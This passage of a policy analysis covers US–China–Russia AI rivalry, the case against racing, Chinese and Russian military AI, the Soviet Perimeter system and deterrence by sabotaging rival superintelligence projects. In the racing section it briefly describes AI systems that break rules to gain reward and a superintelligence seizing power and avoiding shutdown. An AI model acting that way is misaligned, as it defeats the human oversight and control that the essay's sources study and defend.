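The dispute may affect safety more than the pace of development. The two sides were arguing over who decides how the armed forces may use an existing model, and the Pentagon was not asking for a more capable one. Other companies have now seen that if they limit military use, they can lose government work and spend several months in court. In his January strategy, Hegseth also told officials to accept that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its designers intend.

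### Rivalry as a reason not to regulate

Rivalry can also speed up AI without any military spending if it leads a government not to regulate. AI companies then keep investing their own money without having to stop for safety tests or limit what they build. The small size of the Pentagon's contracts is therefore no evidence against this route to superintelligence.

American companies and officials often use this argument. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. OpenAI has argued that restrictions on training AI with copyrighted material would hurt American chances against China. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed that it was important to speed up American innovation and slow down rivals. Much of the lobbying comes from companies that would save money if the government did not restrict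 them. Rendall and colleagues compare these companies with earlier groups that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats for their own benefit.

How much this speeds up AI depends on what the government would have done without a Chinese rival. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that strict rules would delay superintelligence by four years, and that fear of China lowers their chance of passing from 50% to 25%. Rivalry would then make superintelligence arrive one year earlier on average. If Congress would have rejected the rules anyway to protect economic growth, fear of China would have made no difference. The companies would certainly have had other arguments against regulation.

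Fear of China can also lead to controls. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to keep them from China, and Aschenbrenner most urgently called for much stricter security at AI laboratories. These measures mostly slow a rival or protect a lead. Rules that would slow American companies are harder to defend in a race, but they would most directly affect whether superintelligence arrives.

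Rivalry with China seems to matter more in the United States as an argument against regulating AI than as a source of funding. It may be bringing superintelligence closer, but mainly by discouraging limits on a commercial race. If so, better relations with China would remove one of the main objections to such limits, but not the commercial motive for racing.

### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a bad choice even for a country that cares only about its own interests. They count a country as racing when its main goal in AI policy is to reach AGI before others do. The case for racing depends on four assumptions: AGI is possible soon, it gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, national security depends on who gets that advantage, and some other country is racing or will race.

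The simplest objection is that the United States might lose the race. Racing produces more advanced AI, but a rival may be able to copy it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which only the highest level would stop the best-equipped foreign intelligence services. AI companies are generally thought to be at the second or third level. Spies helped the Soviet Union build its atomic bomb, but Soviet factories still had to produce the plutonium. A rival that copied a trained AI model would have the finished product, though it would need enough computers and expertise to run and improve it.

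Theft is also one reason to doubt that the leader would gain a decisive advantage. A country with AI far ahead of today's might defeat a country with today's AI, but fail against one whose AI is only slightly behind its own. Catching up is usually easier than advancing the frontier, and a competitor can train its own model on the answers of a better one. Military strength also depends heavily on large numbers of weapons, which take time to build. An intelligence explosion could overcome these obstacles by widening the gap very quickly. But it would also make AI harder for people to control, and a government that lost control of its AI would have no advantage.

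A race could also cause a war in ways other than a preventive attack or hurried decisions in a crisis. Cheap autonomous weapons could let one side do serious damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, and the other side might eventually threaten nuclear retaliation to stop the attacks. Rendall and colleagues think a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Their greatest concern is that humanity could lose control of AI. Developers train AI partly by rewarding behaviour that looks right, but they cannot tell from this why the system behaves that way. It might behave well in training because it shares its designers' goals, or because behaving well was the easiest way to earn the reward. Some AI systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and no risk of being switched off, so a superintelligence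 with the wrong goal might try to take power from people even if it had no hostility towards them. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more.

Racing makes this worse because safe AI takes longer to build than unsafe AI. In a simple model that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, safety research raises the level of capability that developers can handle safely, while other research raises the level they have reached. Development is safe only while the level they can handle is above the level they have reached. Otherwise they have to stop, but a country in a race is unlikely to let them. Many safety tests are then of little use, because nobody will act on a bad result.

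Speed also reduces the amount of safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next. Supporters of racing reply that researchers need powerful systems to learn how to control them, and that such systems can help with the research. This may be true for technical problems, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that passing laws, negotiating with China and keeping AI away from criminals take time however good the AI is. A small group could also use even a perfectly obedient superintelligence to seize power.

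### The reply that restraint helps China

Supporters of racing reply that most of these dangers remain if the United States holds back and China does not. China could still lose control of its AI or use it to dominate others, and the United States would have given up its chance to prevent this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice as a game between two countries. Higher payoffs are better for the country making the choice, and their order matters more than their exact size.

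| Outcome for one country | Racers' view | After counting the dangers | After also doubting a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival does not | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Its rival races and it does not | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the racers' view, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does. A country scores 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both therefore race and score 2, although each would score 3 if both held back.

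In the last column, racing no longer brings any gain against a rival that holds back, but it still gives 1 instead of 0 against a rival that races. A country that could not influence its rival would therefore never do worse by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case also requires that American racing make Chinese racing more likely. They argue that it does, because it convinces China that it has to race to avoid defeat.

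The same numbers show how strong this effect has to be. Suppose China would certainly race if the United States did, so the United States would get 1 by racing. It would get 3 by holding back if China also held back, and 0 if China raced anyway. Holding back is better on average if the chance that China races anyway is below two-thirds.

The threshold depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. If losing control of AI would be worse than Chinese domination, the value of both countries racing could fall below 0, and the United States should then hold back even if it were certain that China would race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility without deciding whether it holds. A supporter of racing could reply that China might lose control while racing alone, which would lower the value in the last row too.

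A country that does not race can also try to influence whether its rival does. The two governments could agree on safety tests or on a limit to what anyone builds, with inspections and penalties for cheating. Aschenbrenner's objection is strongest against such a deal, because inspectors would have to catch small violations quickly if a few months' lead were decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that enforcement would have to be very strong and that few concrete proposals for it exist. They also admit that if countries cannot agree and AGI does give a decisive advantage, racing may be one of the few ways a country can protect itself.

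Sharing safety research is easier because no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This did not require trust or an end to the arms race. Sharing safety research would not stop a race to superintelligence, but it could make the outcome less dangerous whoever won.

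Stronger security at AI laboratories should also appeal to both camps. It would preserve the lead that Aschenbrenner wants and let the United States slow down with less fear that China would catch up by theft. The remaining disagreement is largely about how China would respond to American restraint. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is racing to superintelligence now, which makes restraint look more promising, but Aschenbrenner warned about what China would do once its leaders took AGI seriously.

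## Military AI in China and Russia

China and Russia both want AI that makes their armed forces more effective, but there is much less evidence that either government is trying to build superintelligence. In China, companies are pursuing AGI with some help from the state, while the government focuses on spreading AI through the economy and the army. Russia has too few computers and researchers to compete at the frontier, but it has the world's largest nuclear stockpile and has relied more on nuclear weapons when its other forces looked weak.

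### What the Chinese government plans

In March 2026 China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030. In it the government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This is the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, according to Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*. Trivium reads the cautious wording as a sign that Beijing is not yet convinced that building ever larger models is the only way to reach AGI.

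The reference to AGI in China's five-year plan takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, according to *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Commenters disagreed about what the Chinese phrase translated as "AGI" means. One argued that Chinese AI plans have used the same words since 2017 and that a better translation is "general-purpose AI", meaning AI that can do many kinds of task, however well it does them. Another replied that a five-year plan matters more than the 2017 document because its priorities usually affect officials' promotions.

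AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* reports that much of the plan's text on developing AI comes almost word for word from an August 2025 programme for using AI across the economy. The government's economic targets also suggest a focus on ordinary uses of AI, since China could meet them without AGI. According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), the government wants AI, by 2030, to be a $100 billion industry that adds more than $1 trillion of value to other industries.

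Economists estimate that Chinese state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to enikos.gr's *Το σχέδιο του για να κατακτήσει το μέλλον της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of New York Times reporting. In 2025 the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more. But American private investors put $285 billion into AI in 2025 alone, so China's public money partly makes up for its shortage of private investment.

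Chinese leaders also have a reason to distrust superintelligence, because they want AI that they can monitor and steer, as *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) stresses. In July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to NDTV's *Explained*. That November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI in an intelligence explosion could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The journal did not call for a slowdown, and its warning may not reflect government policy. Leaders who believe the warning could decide to restrain AI or decide that China must build superintelligence first.

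### "Intelligentized" warfare

Chinese military planners divide modernisation into three overlapping phases. The army first acquires modern machines, then links its weapons and sensors through digital networks, and finally uses AI to automate operations and decisions. They call the last phase "intelligentized" warfare, and the new Five-Year Plan makes it a priority, according to the defence publisher Janes.

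*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for suppliers that China's army published in 2023 and 2024. The army wants drone swarms that find and attack targets together, tools for making deepfakes, and systems that predict an enemy's next move, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. It is also paying for underwater vehicles and sensors that might one day track American submarines worldwide. That ability would affect the nuclear balance more than anything else the army requested, because submarines carry the American missiles that are hardest to destroy.

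These requests show what the army wants, though some of it may never work. Many had short deadlines, which suit cheap experiments with existing technology. An army might buy such things whether or not it expected superintelligence within a few years.

The army has mostly bought its AI from traditional suppliers. Georgetown University's CSET found 2,857 AI-related contract awards from the same two years, made to 1,560 organisations. Of the 15 that won most often, 11 were state-owned companies or defence research institutes.

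The Chinese army's interest in frontier models has grown. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that in November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives described purchasing records that name commercial Chinese models. In one record, the army asked for a model from DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, to practise "intelligent attack" on computer networks. The committees also reported that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited Zhipu, another leading developer. They had only "moderate confidence" that the visits showed a working relationship, and did not know what the visitors discussed.

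Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had also trained defence systems on the answers of American models from OpenAI and Anthropic (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Like the Pentagon, the Chinese army is mainly adapting AI that companies developed for other customers.

### Machines and commanders

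China's official army newspaper insists that human commanders will always make the decisions. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched its articles for this message and found 45 examples in 2018 and 153 in 2025. The number of articles about AI grew more slowly, from 967 to 2,513. Lim counted key phrases, which shows the army's official position and how often the newspaper repeats it, but not what officers believe.

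Xi has removed most of China's senior commanders. By January 2026 only he and one other member remained on the seven-person commission that runs the armed forces, and the other had never commanded troops in the field. Lim argues that Xi's distrust of his officers explains both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI, since Xi hopes machines can make up for the officers' weaknesses. But Xi may have removed them for corruption or disloyalty, with no thought of AI. Either way, a leader with few experienced advisers may rely more heavily on what a computer recommends in a crisis, even if he makes every final decision himself.

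### Chinese companies and AGI

Chinese AI companies talk about AGI much more openly than the government does. DeepSeek wants to become a "driving force" in developing AGI and plans to at least double the size of every department, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. Zhipu raised $5 billion in 2026 and said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds on its next models and a "fully self-training system".

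In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other institutions published a five-stage road map for AI that improves itself. In the first stage, an AI system makes improvements that engineers have designed. Later it chooses its own improvements and decides what new information it needs, and in the last stage it refines the methods AI uses to improve. The researchers gave no timetable, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, calls self-improvement a critical path to AGI but warns that it creates new risks for human oversight.

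jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. This may make less difference than it seems to, because a company could start an intelligence explosion while aiming only for a better product.

### Chips and the gap with the United States

China's most serious shortage is of advanced chips. The United States restricts their sale, and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, cannot sell them to China. Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at Tencent, named lithography as a main bottleneck at a January 2026 meeting of Chinese AI leaders, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

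Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts some Americans' expectation that China's other advantages will make up for its shortage of chips. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips. Few Chinese researchers are returning from the United States, either. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

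China's best models are only months behind the American ones. One reason may be distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. American critics have accused several leading Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale, according to USCC's *China Bulletin April 2 2026* (2026). Distillation helps a company stay close behind the leader more than it helps the company take the lead, because a leader has no better model to copy. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies that depend on distillation would probably slow down too. The small gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that China would quickly overtake a more cautious United States.

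Rivalry also holds China back through the chip controls. CSET concludes that loosening them would help the Chinese army develop AI. If the controls have deprived Chinese developers of more computing power than state support has given them, rivalry has so far slowed China's progress towards superintelligence. The effect could reverse if the controls lead China to build a chip industry it would not otherwise have built.

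### Is China racing?

In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI governance, and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close. Its top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. In their view the race to AGI is between American companies.

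Rendall and colleagues agree, and add that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are still missing. Their absence is weaker evidence, since a successful secret programme would leave few public traces. But chips are so scarce in China that a very large secret programme would probably leave Chinese companies noticeably short of them.

The opposing case starts with what Chinese officials say. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described AI as the main battleground with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). Xi has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally. The state also gives money and computing power to an industry whose leading companies want to build AGI and are close behind their American rivals.

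Both sides can be right about the facts because they are describing different things. Reaching AGI first is not the Chinese government's main goal in AI, so the government is not racing by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's standard, but some Chinese companies may be. A government that subsidises these companies to compete with America could still bring superintelligence closer without deciding to build it. The government's position could also change quickly. The companies already have the staff and the models, so if leaders became convinced that AGI was decisive, they would only need to redirect chips and money.

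### Russia's drones

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Russia has not come close to leading, but it has used simpler AI extensively in its war against Ukraine.

Military AI is used mainly in drones. A pilot normally steers an attack drone by radio and often loses contact in the last few hundred metres because defenders jam the signal. If the drone has image recognition on board, the pilot can mark a target before losing contact and the drone flies the rest of the way itself. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets without a pilot. The Ukrainians found an American-designed Nvidia processor on a Chinese-made circuit board inside it. Their account comes from one side in the war, and even if the V2U can select its own targets, it may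 do so poorly.

Russia also guides drones through a long fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them, which protects them from jamming without any AI. Its engineers appear to want whatever works cheaply. The software in these drones runs on a single small processor, so improving it brings Russia little closer to frontier AI.

### Why Russia is behind

Frontier AI requires far more computing power than Russia has. In its revised AI strategy of 2024, the government aimed to raise Russia's supercomputing capacity from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to at least one exaflop by 2030 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). About 1,000 to 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can provide one exaflop, depending on how precise the calculations are. The American company xAI installed 100,000 of those chips in a single data centre in 2024.

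Sanctions make it hard to buy more, and the war has driven skilled people away. Russia's digital minister said that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, left in 2022, although most kept working for Russian companies. Yandex, one of the two main Russian developers of language models, built a 2025 model on Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released for anyone to use.

Russian officials mostly present AI as a way to grow the economy and gain independence from foreign technology. When superintelligence comes up, it can be a way to criticise America. In September 2026 the state news agency TASS quoted Alexander Stepanov, a Russian military expert, as claiming that American leaders accept a risk to humanity's existence as long as Washington controls military AI. He is one commentator in a state outlet, so his remarks are weak evidence of government policy. But a Russian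 leader who believed him would see the American AI programme as a threat that Russia's own programme could not match.

### Nuclear weapons as compensation

Russia has responded to military weakness with nuclear weapons before. In 1993, when its army was in poor condition after the Soviet collapse, it dropped the Soviet Union's 1982 promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Later, Russia could not match American missile defences, so it developed new nuclear weapons to get round them. Putin presented several in 2018, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone.

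Putin also widened the conditions for nuclear use in November 2024, during the war in Ukraine. Russia's policy now allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territory, whereas previously the attack had to threaten the existence of the state. Putin did not act on his nuclear threats when Russian troops retreated in the autumn of 2022, or when Ukraine occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024.

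### Perimeter

The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter, often known as the "Dead Hand", to make sure it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. The best evidence suggests that the system was only semi-automatic, although people often describe it as a machine that would launch Russia's missiles by itself. That evidence comes largely from Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on the system, and from other participants whom the journalist David Hoffman interviewed for his book *The Dead Hand* (2009).

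In their account, the leadership could activate Perimeter in a crisis. A small crew in a deep bunker then checked whether the leaders had given permission in advance, whether the crew had lost contact with them, and whether sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If all three conditions were met, the crew could launch rockets that flew over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. In a test in November 1984, one of these rockets triggered the launch of an intercontinental missile. Perimeter entered service in 1985. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a version without a crew and rejected it.

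Much less is known about Perimeter today. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it existed and was on duty. Russia has not published how its sensors work, when it is active or what its crew may decide, and there is no good public evidence that a computer can order a launch alone.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely because a leader who received a warning of attack would not have to fire at once for fear of dying before he could retaliate, and so would have time to find out whether the warning was false. But the Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could not deter the United States. Perimeter also created a new way for a war to start, if communications failed during a crisis and the sensors gave a false reading. In 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev brought up the "Dead Hand" in a public quarrel with Trump, who said he had responded by ordering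 two nuclear submarines into position.

### Would a country that fell behind rely more on nuclear weapons?

Russia's record supports the idea that a country losing the AI race would make more nuclear threats, and so do other cases. In the 1950s the United States and its European allies planned to use nuclear weapons early in a war because the Soviet army was larger than theirs. Pakistan, which faces a larger Indian army, refuses to rule out using nuclear weapons first.

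Weakness makes nuclear threats more attractive, but governments can still choose not to make them. China, the main example, was far weaker than both superpowers for decades, yet it kept a small arsenal and has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first.

There is less evidence on automation. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet system as a precedent and suggest that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind. A 2022 North Korean law calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. This is close to what Rendall and colleagues fear, although the law may refer to orders given to officers in advance rather than to a machine.

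In both cases the motive was fear that an attack would destroy the leadership before it could respond. Falling behind in AI would probably matter most if it created the same fear, for example because a rival's AI seemed able to find mobile missiles or disrupt communications. A government would have little reason to automate retaliation just because a rival had better chatbots or a faster-growing economy.

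A country that is behind in AI also has good reasons not to automate. Its systems would be less reliable, and a more advanced rival might hack or deceive them. It could put more missiles on mobile launchers instead, or authorise officers in advance to retaliate. But the Soviet Union built Perimeter with the technology of the 1970s and 1980s, so a frightened government could build something similar without advanced AI.

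The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to a similar statement in November 2024. Russia had made no comparable public pledge by then. Such pledges are hard to verify, and a system like Perimeter might comply with them, because a human crew would make the final decision.

### Two racers and a third nuclear power

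A race between the United States and China would probably be less stable with Russia left behind than if they were the only nuclear powers involved. The United States and China can each hope to win, or they can agree to slow down together. Russia would lose if either won, and it might gain little from an agreement, since one that kept the two leaders level would still leave both ahead of Russia. Russia would therefore have less reason than they would to respect the agreement and more reason to disrupt it.

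American measures against China could also unintentionally frighten Russia. If AI helped the United States find Chinese mobile missiles, it would probably help find Russian ones too. Moscow might then put its forces on higher alert, and Washington would have to decide whether Russia was reacting to US policy on China or preparing to attack. Any American response to Russia could then alarm China.

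Two things could limit the danger. Russia can build on much of China's AI progress, as Yandex did with Qwen, and closer cooperation would make the race a contest between two blocs. China might not want to share its best systems, though, especially if it thought they would be decisive. Russia's large nuclear arsenal also makes a decisive strategic advantage harder to achieve, because a winner seeking to dominate everyone would have to disarm two nuclear powers instead of one. As long as Russia is confident that it can retaliate, being behind in AI threatens its influence and economy more than its survival.

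## Deterring a superintelligence project by threat of sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the great powers could deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI. They call this state of mutual deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already close to it. If they are right, rivalry between states could prevent superintelligence instead of producing it, but a government that carried out the threat might be attacking a nuclear power.

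### How the threat would work

A country that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. It may be able to dominate them if it keeps control of the AI, and the AI may threaten every country if it loses control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project even if they cannot tell which would happen.

Rival governments would probably start by spying on the project to learn how far it had got. They could then damage it secretly, for example by having a hacker or a bribed employee spoil a training run, the long computation in which an AI model learns. More openly, they could launch cyberattacks on the data centres or, as a last resort, bomb the centres or the power stations that supply them. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney reads the proposal as a prediction that governments will use force against a rival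 that races to build artificial superintelligence (ASI).

To keep the situation stable, governments would tell one another in advance which actions would provoke which responses. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people. They would also let rivals see enough of the work inside to tell an ordinary commercial system from a bid for superintelligence.

The comparison between mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and mutual assured destruction is misleading in one respect. Under MAIM, a government has to decide from intelligence reports when to act, and it has to act before its rival has harmed anyone, whereas a nuclear power in peacetime only has to protect its weapons and wait. MAIM is closer to the preventive attacks that American leaders considered against Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes but never carried out.

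### The Manhattan Trap

Three months earlier, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) had also predicted that a race would invite attack, but used this as an argument for a treaty. The paper starts from two beliefs behind the case for racing: that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. If so, the Chinese and Russian governments would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack before the Americans finished it.

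American nuclear retaliation could be as bad for China as losing the race. But Katzke and Futerman think Chinese leaders might expect to keep the conflict limited after a small attack, because the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear war. If a cyberattack or a few conventional missiles had a fair chance of removing the American lead, attacking could look better to them than waiting for defeat. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

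The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals did not realise what superintelligence meant, but then they would not be racing, and it would not need to race either. It could try to hide the project, but the enormous data centres, electricity use and many researchers involved would be hard to hide. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but the race would then be very close, and the United States would lose the spare time for safety work that Aschenbrenner counts on.

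If Chinese spies can steal the trained model, China keeps up and the American effort gains little. Security good enough to prevent the theft would give China more reason to use force.

The argument about ignorance is less convincing than the others. The Chinese government may not be racing now, but Washington could fear that it will start later, and so want to finish first. Racing against a rival that has not yet started can make sense on the racers' own assumptions, though it becomes more dangerous if the rival recognizes the threat partway through the race.

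Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. These are the payoffs they use as an illustration:

| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Neither races | 10 |
| It races and its rival does not | 2 |
| Both race | 1 |
| Its rival races and it does not | 0 |

A country that holds back gets 10 if its rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races. A country that races gets 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if the rival also races. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, a country expects 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, from racing. Holding back is better when q is above one-ninth, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think even far-from-perfect inspections could make a treaty work.

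That low threshold depends on how bad it is to be the only country that holds back. In the table, holding back alone is barely worse than both countries racing, because Katzke and Futerman think a race would itself be disastrous. If holding back alone were worth −70 instead of 0, a country would need to be about 90% sure that its rival would also hold back before doing so itself.

They give another example that shows how much trust matters. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control. They also think that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which they consider as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival would then build it. Inspections could change that decision by lowering the chance that China builds it to below 10%.

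### Seeing a project in time

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis relates MAIM to an earlier proposal by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for an international ban on frontier AI development and said participating countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. Such threats assume that outsiders can detect some level of progress and interrupt it early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI.

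Katzke and Futerman argue that the huge data centres a superintelligence project requires today would be easy to spot by satellite. They add that detection could become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

An intelligence explosion could begin when a company lets its AI systems design their successors on computers it already owns, with no new construction visible to satellites. Rivals would then depend on spies and hackers to detect it. Poor security at AI companies would help them, so the stricter security that Aschenbrenner recommends could leave rivals with weaker evidence when deciding whether to attack.

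### Agreeing on a line

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja single out what they call an intelligence recursion, in which developers give AI systems broad freedom to design their successors with minimal human oversight. They argue that this would alarm even a country's allies, because loss of control would threaten them too.

An AI's freedom and human oversight of it are matters of degree, so a company could hand over a little more of its research to AI every month without ever taking a step that looked like a bid for sole control. A limit on the size of data centres would be easier to check, but it would also restrict ordinary commercial AI.

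A clear line has disadvantages too. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that governments make a threat more believable when they say exactly what would trigger it. But the rival then also learns how far it can safely go, whereas a vaguer threat might have kept it further away. Leaders also dislike committing themselves in advance. In the past decade, both American and Russian leaders have failed to act after a rival crossed a line they had drawn.

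Two other contributors to that collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are so similar that inspectors would have to examine the systems closely, and so widespread that close inspection would expose other secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but think superintelligence is an exception, since a project to build it would look different from most civilian AI work and no economy would yet depend on it. Their argument is more plausible for a separate government project than for the companies nearest to superintelligence, which develop it alongside the AI they sell.

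Rivals must also care enough to act. Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis doubt that governments have the foresight to consider aggressive measures against a rival racing to build superintelligence, according to AI Frontiers. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that national security officials will be aware of the stakes. The warning in the Chinese party journal *Qiushi* about an intelligence explosion somewhat supports their reply, but a government can understand the danger and still decide not to attack.

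Mueller suggests that China might decide against sabotage if its leaders expect to copy an American AGI and put it to better use. In that case they may be happy to let the Americans reach AGI first, and sabotaging research they want to steal would be counterproductive. They may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

### Stopping a project without starting a nuclear war

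An attacker has many possible targets, including laboratories, chip factories, power lines, the models themselves and the people who build them. The defender cannot protect them all, and the attacker can choose the weakest. But Mueller points out that the American AI industry is large and varied, so crippling it with bombs or missiles would take more than a few small strikes. Even if an attack destroyed a data centre, the developers would still know how to build the model and would probably have copies of it elsewhere.

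Past attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that sabotage often delays a project at best. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding a secret programme to enrich uranium. Unlike Iraq, the United States and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

A full-scale attack on either country's AI industry could well provoke nuclear retaliation. Mueller thinks attacks below some level would have little or no chance of doing so, but nobody can be certain in advance where that level is. Attacks small enough to hide or deny may also do little damage. MAIM's most serious weakness is probably that any attack strong enough to stop a project may be too dangerous to carry out.

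A government might therefore sabotage its rival repeatedly on a small scale. This could delay superintelligence but also make nuclear war more likely. If each operation had a hypothetical 1% chance of escalating to nuclear war, ten would carry a total risk of almost 10%.

Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack. A country can protect its AI industry so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to punish the attacker, or reassure its rival that attacking is unnecessary. MAIM conflicts with the first, because it requires each country's projects to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept this, but every government would have a reason to make its own data centres harder to destroy. The private companies that own most American data centres would also want to protect them.

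They would also disagree about where to build. MAIM requires data centres far from cities so that an attack is less likely to lead to war. A government that wants to deter an attack may prefer sites near cities because, as Mueller notes, placing likely targets near civilians makes a threat to escalate more believable.

Threatening punishment works badly against a country that is losing the race. Mueller and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr compare such a country to a chess player who gladly gives up a rook to take the opponent's queen. If China destroyed the leading American project and the United States destroyed a weaker Chinese one in return, China might still think it had gained. To deter such an attack, the United States would have to threaten something worse than an equal response, and China might not believe the threat. Punishment also requires knowing who was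 responsible, which may be hard to establish after a cyberattack.

Mueller, citing a RAND paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, notes that a country with AGI might also strike its rivals to keep them from catching up. A threat to sabotage AI projects would then help that country keep its monopoly, which is the outcome MAIM is meant to prevent.

Overall, Mueller is fairly optimistic. Deterrence has usually worked, and wars between great powers are the easiest to deter because their costs are so obvious. He sees no clear reason why it should work less well for AI unless leaders believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. He therefore advises the United States not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, though he admits that AI companies have strong reasons to do so when raising money.

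### Kreps's case for moving faster

In her contribution to Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps proposes reducing the risk of attack by shortening the period in which rivals have to guess. From 1945 to 1962, she notes, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects the years just before AGI to be similar, and fears that a government that assumes the worst may strike early.

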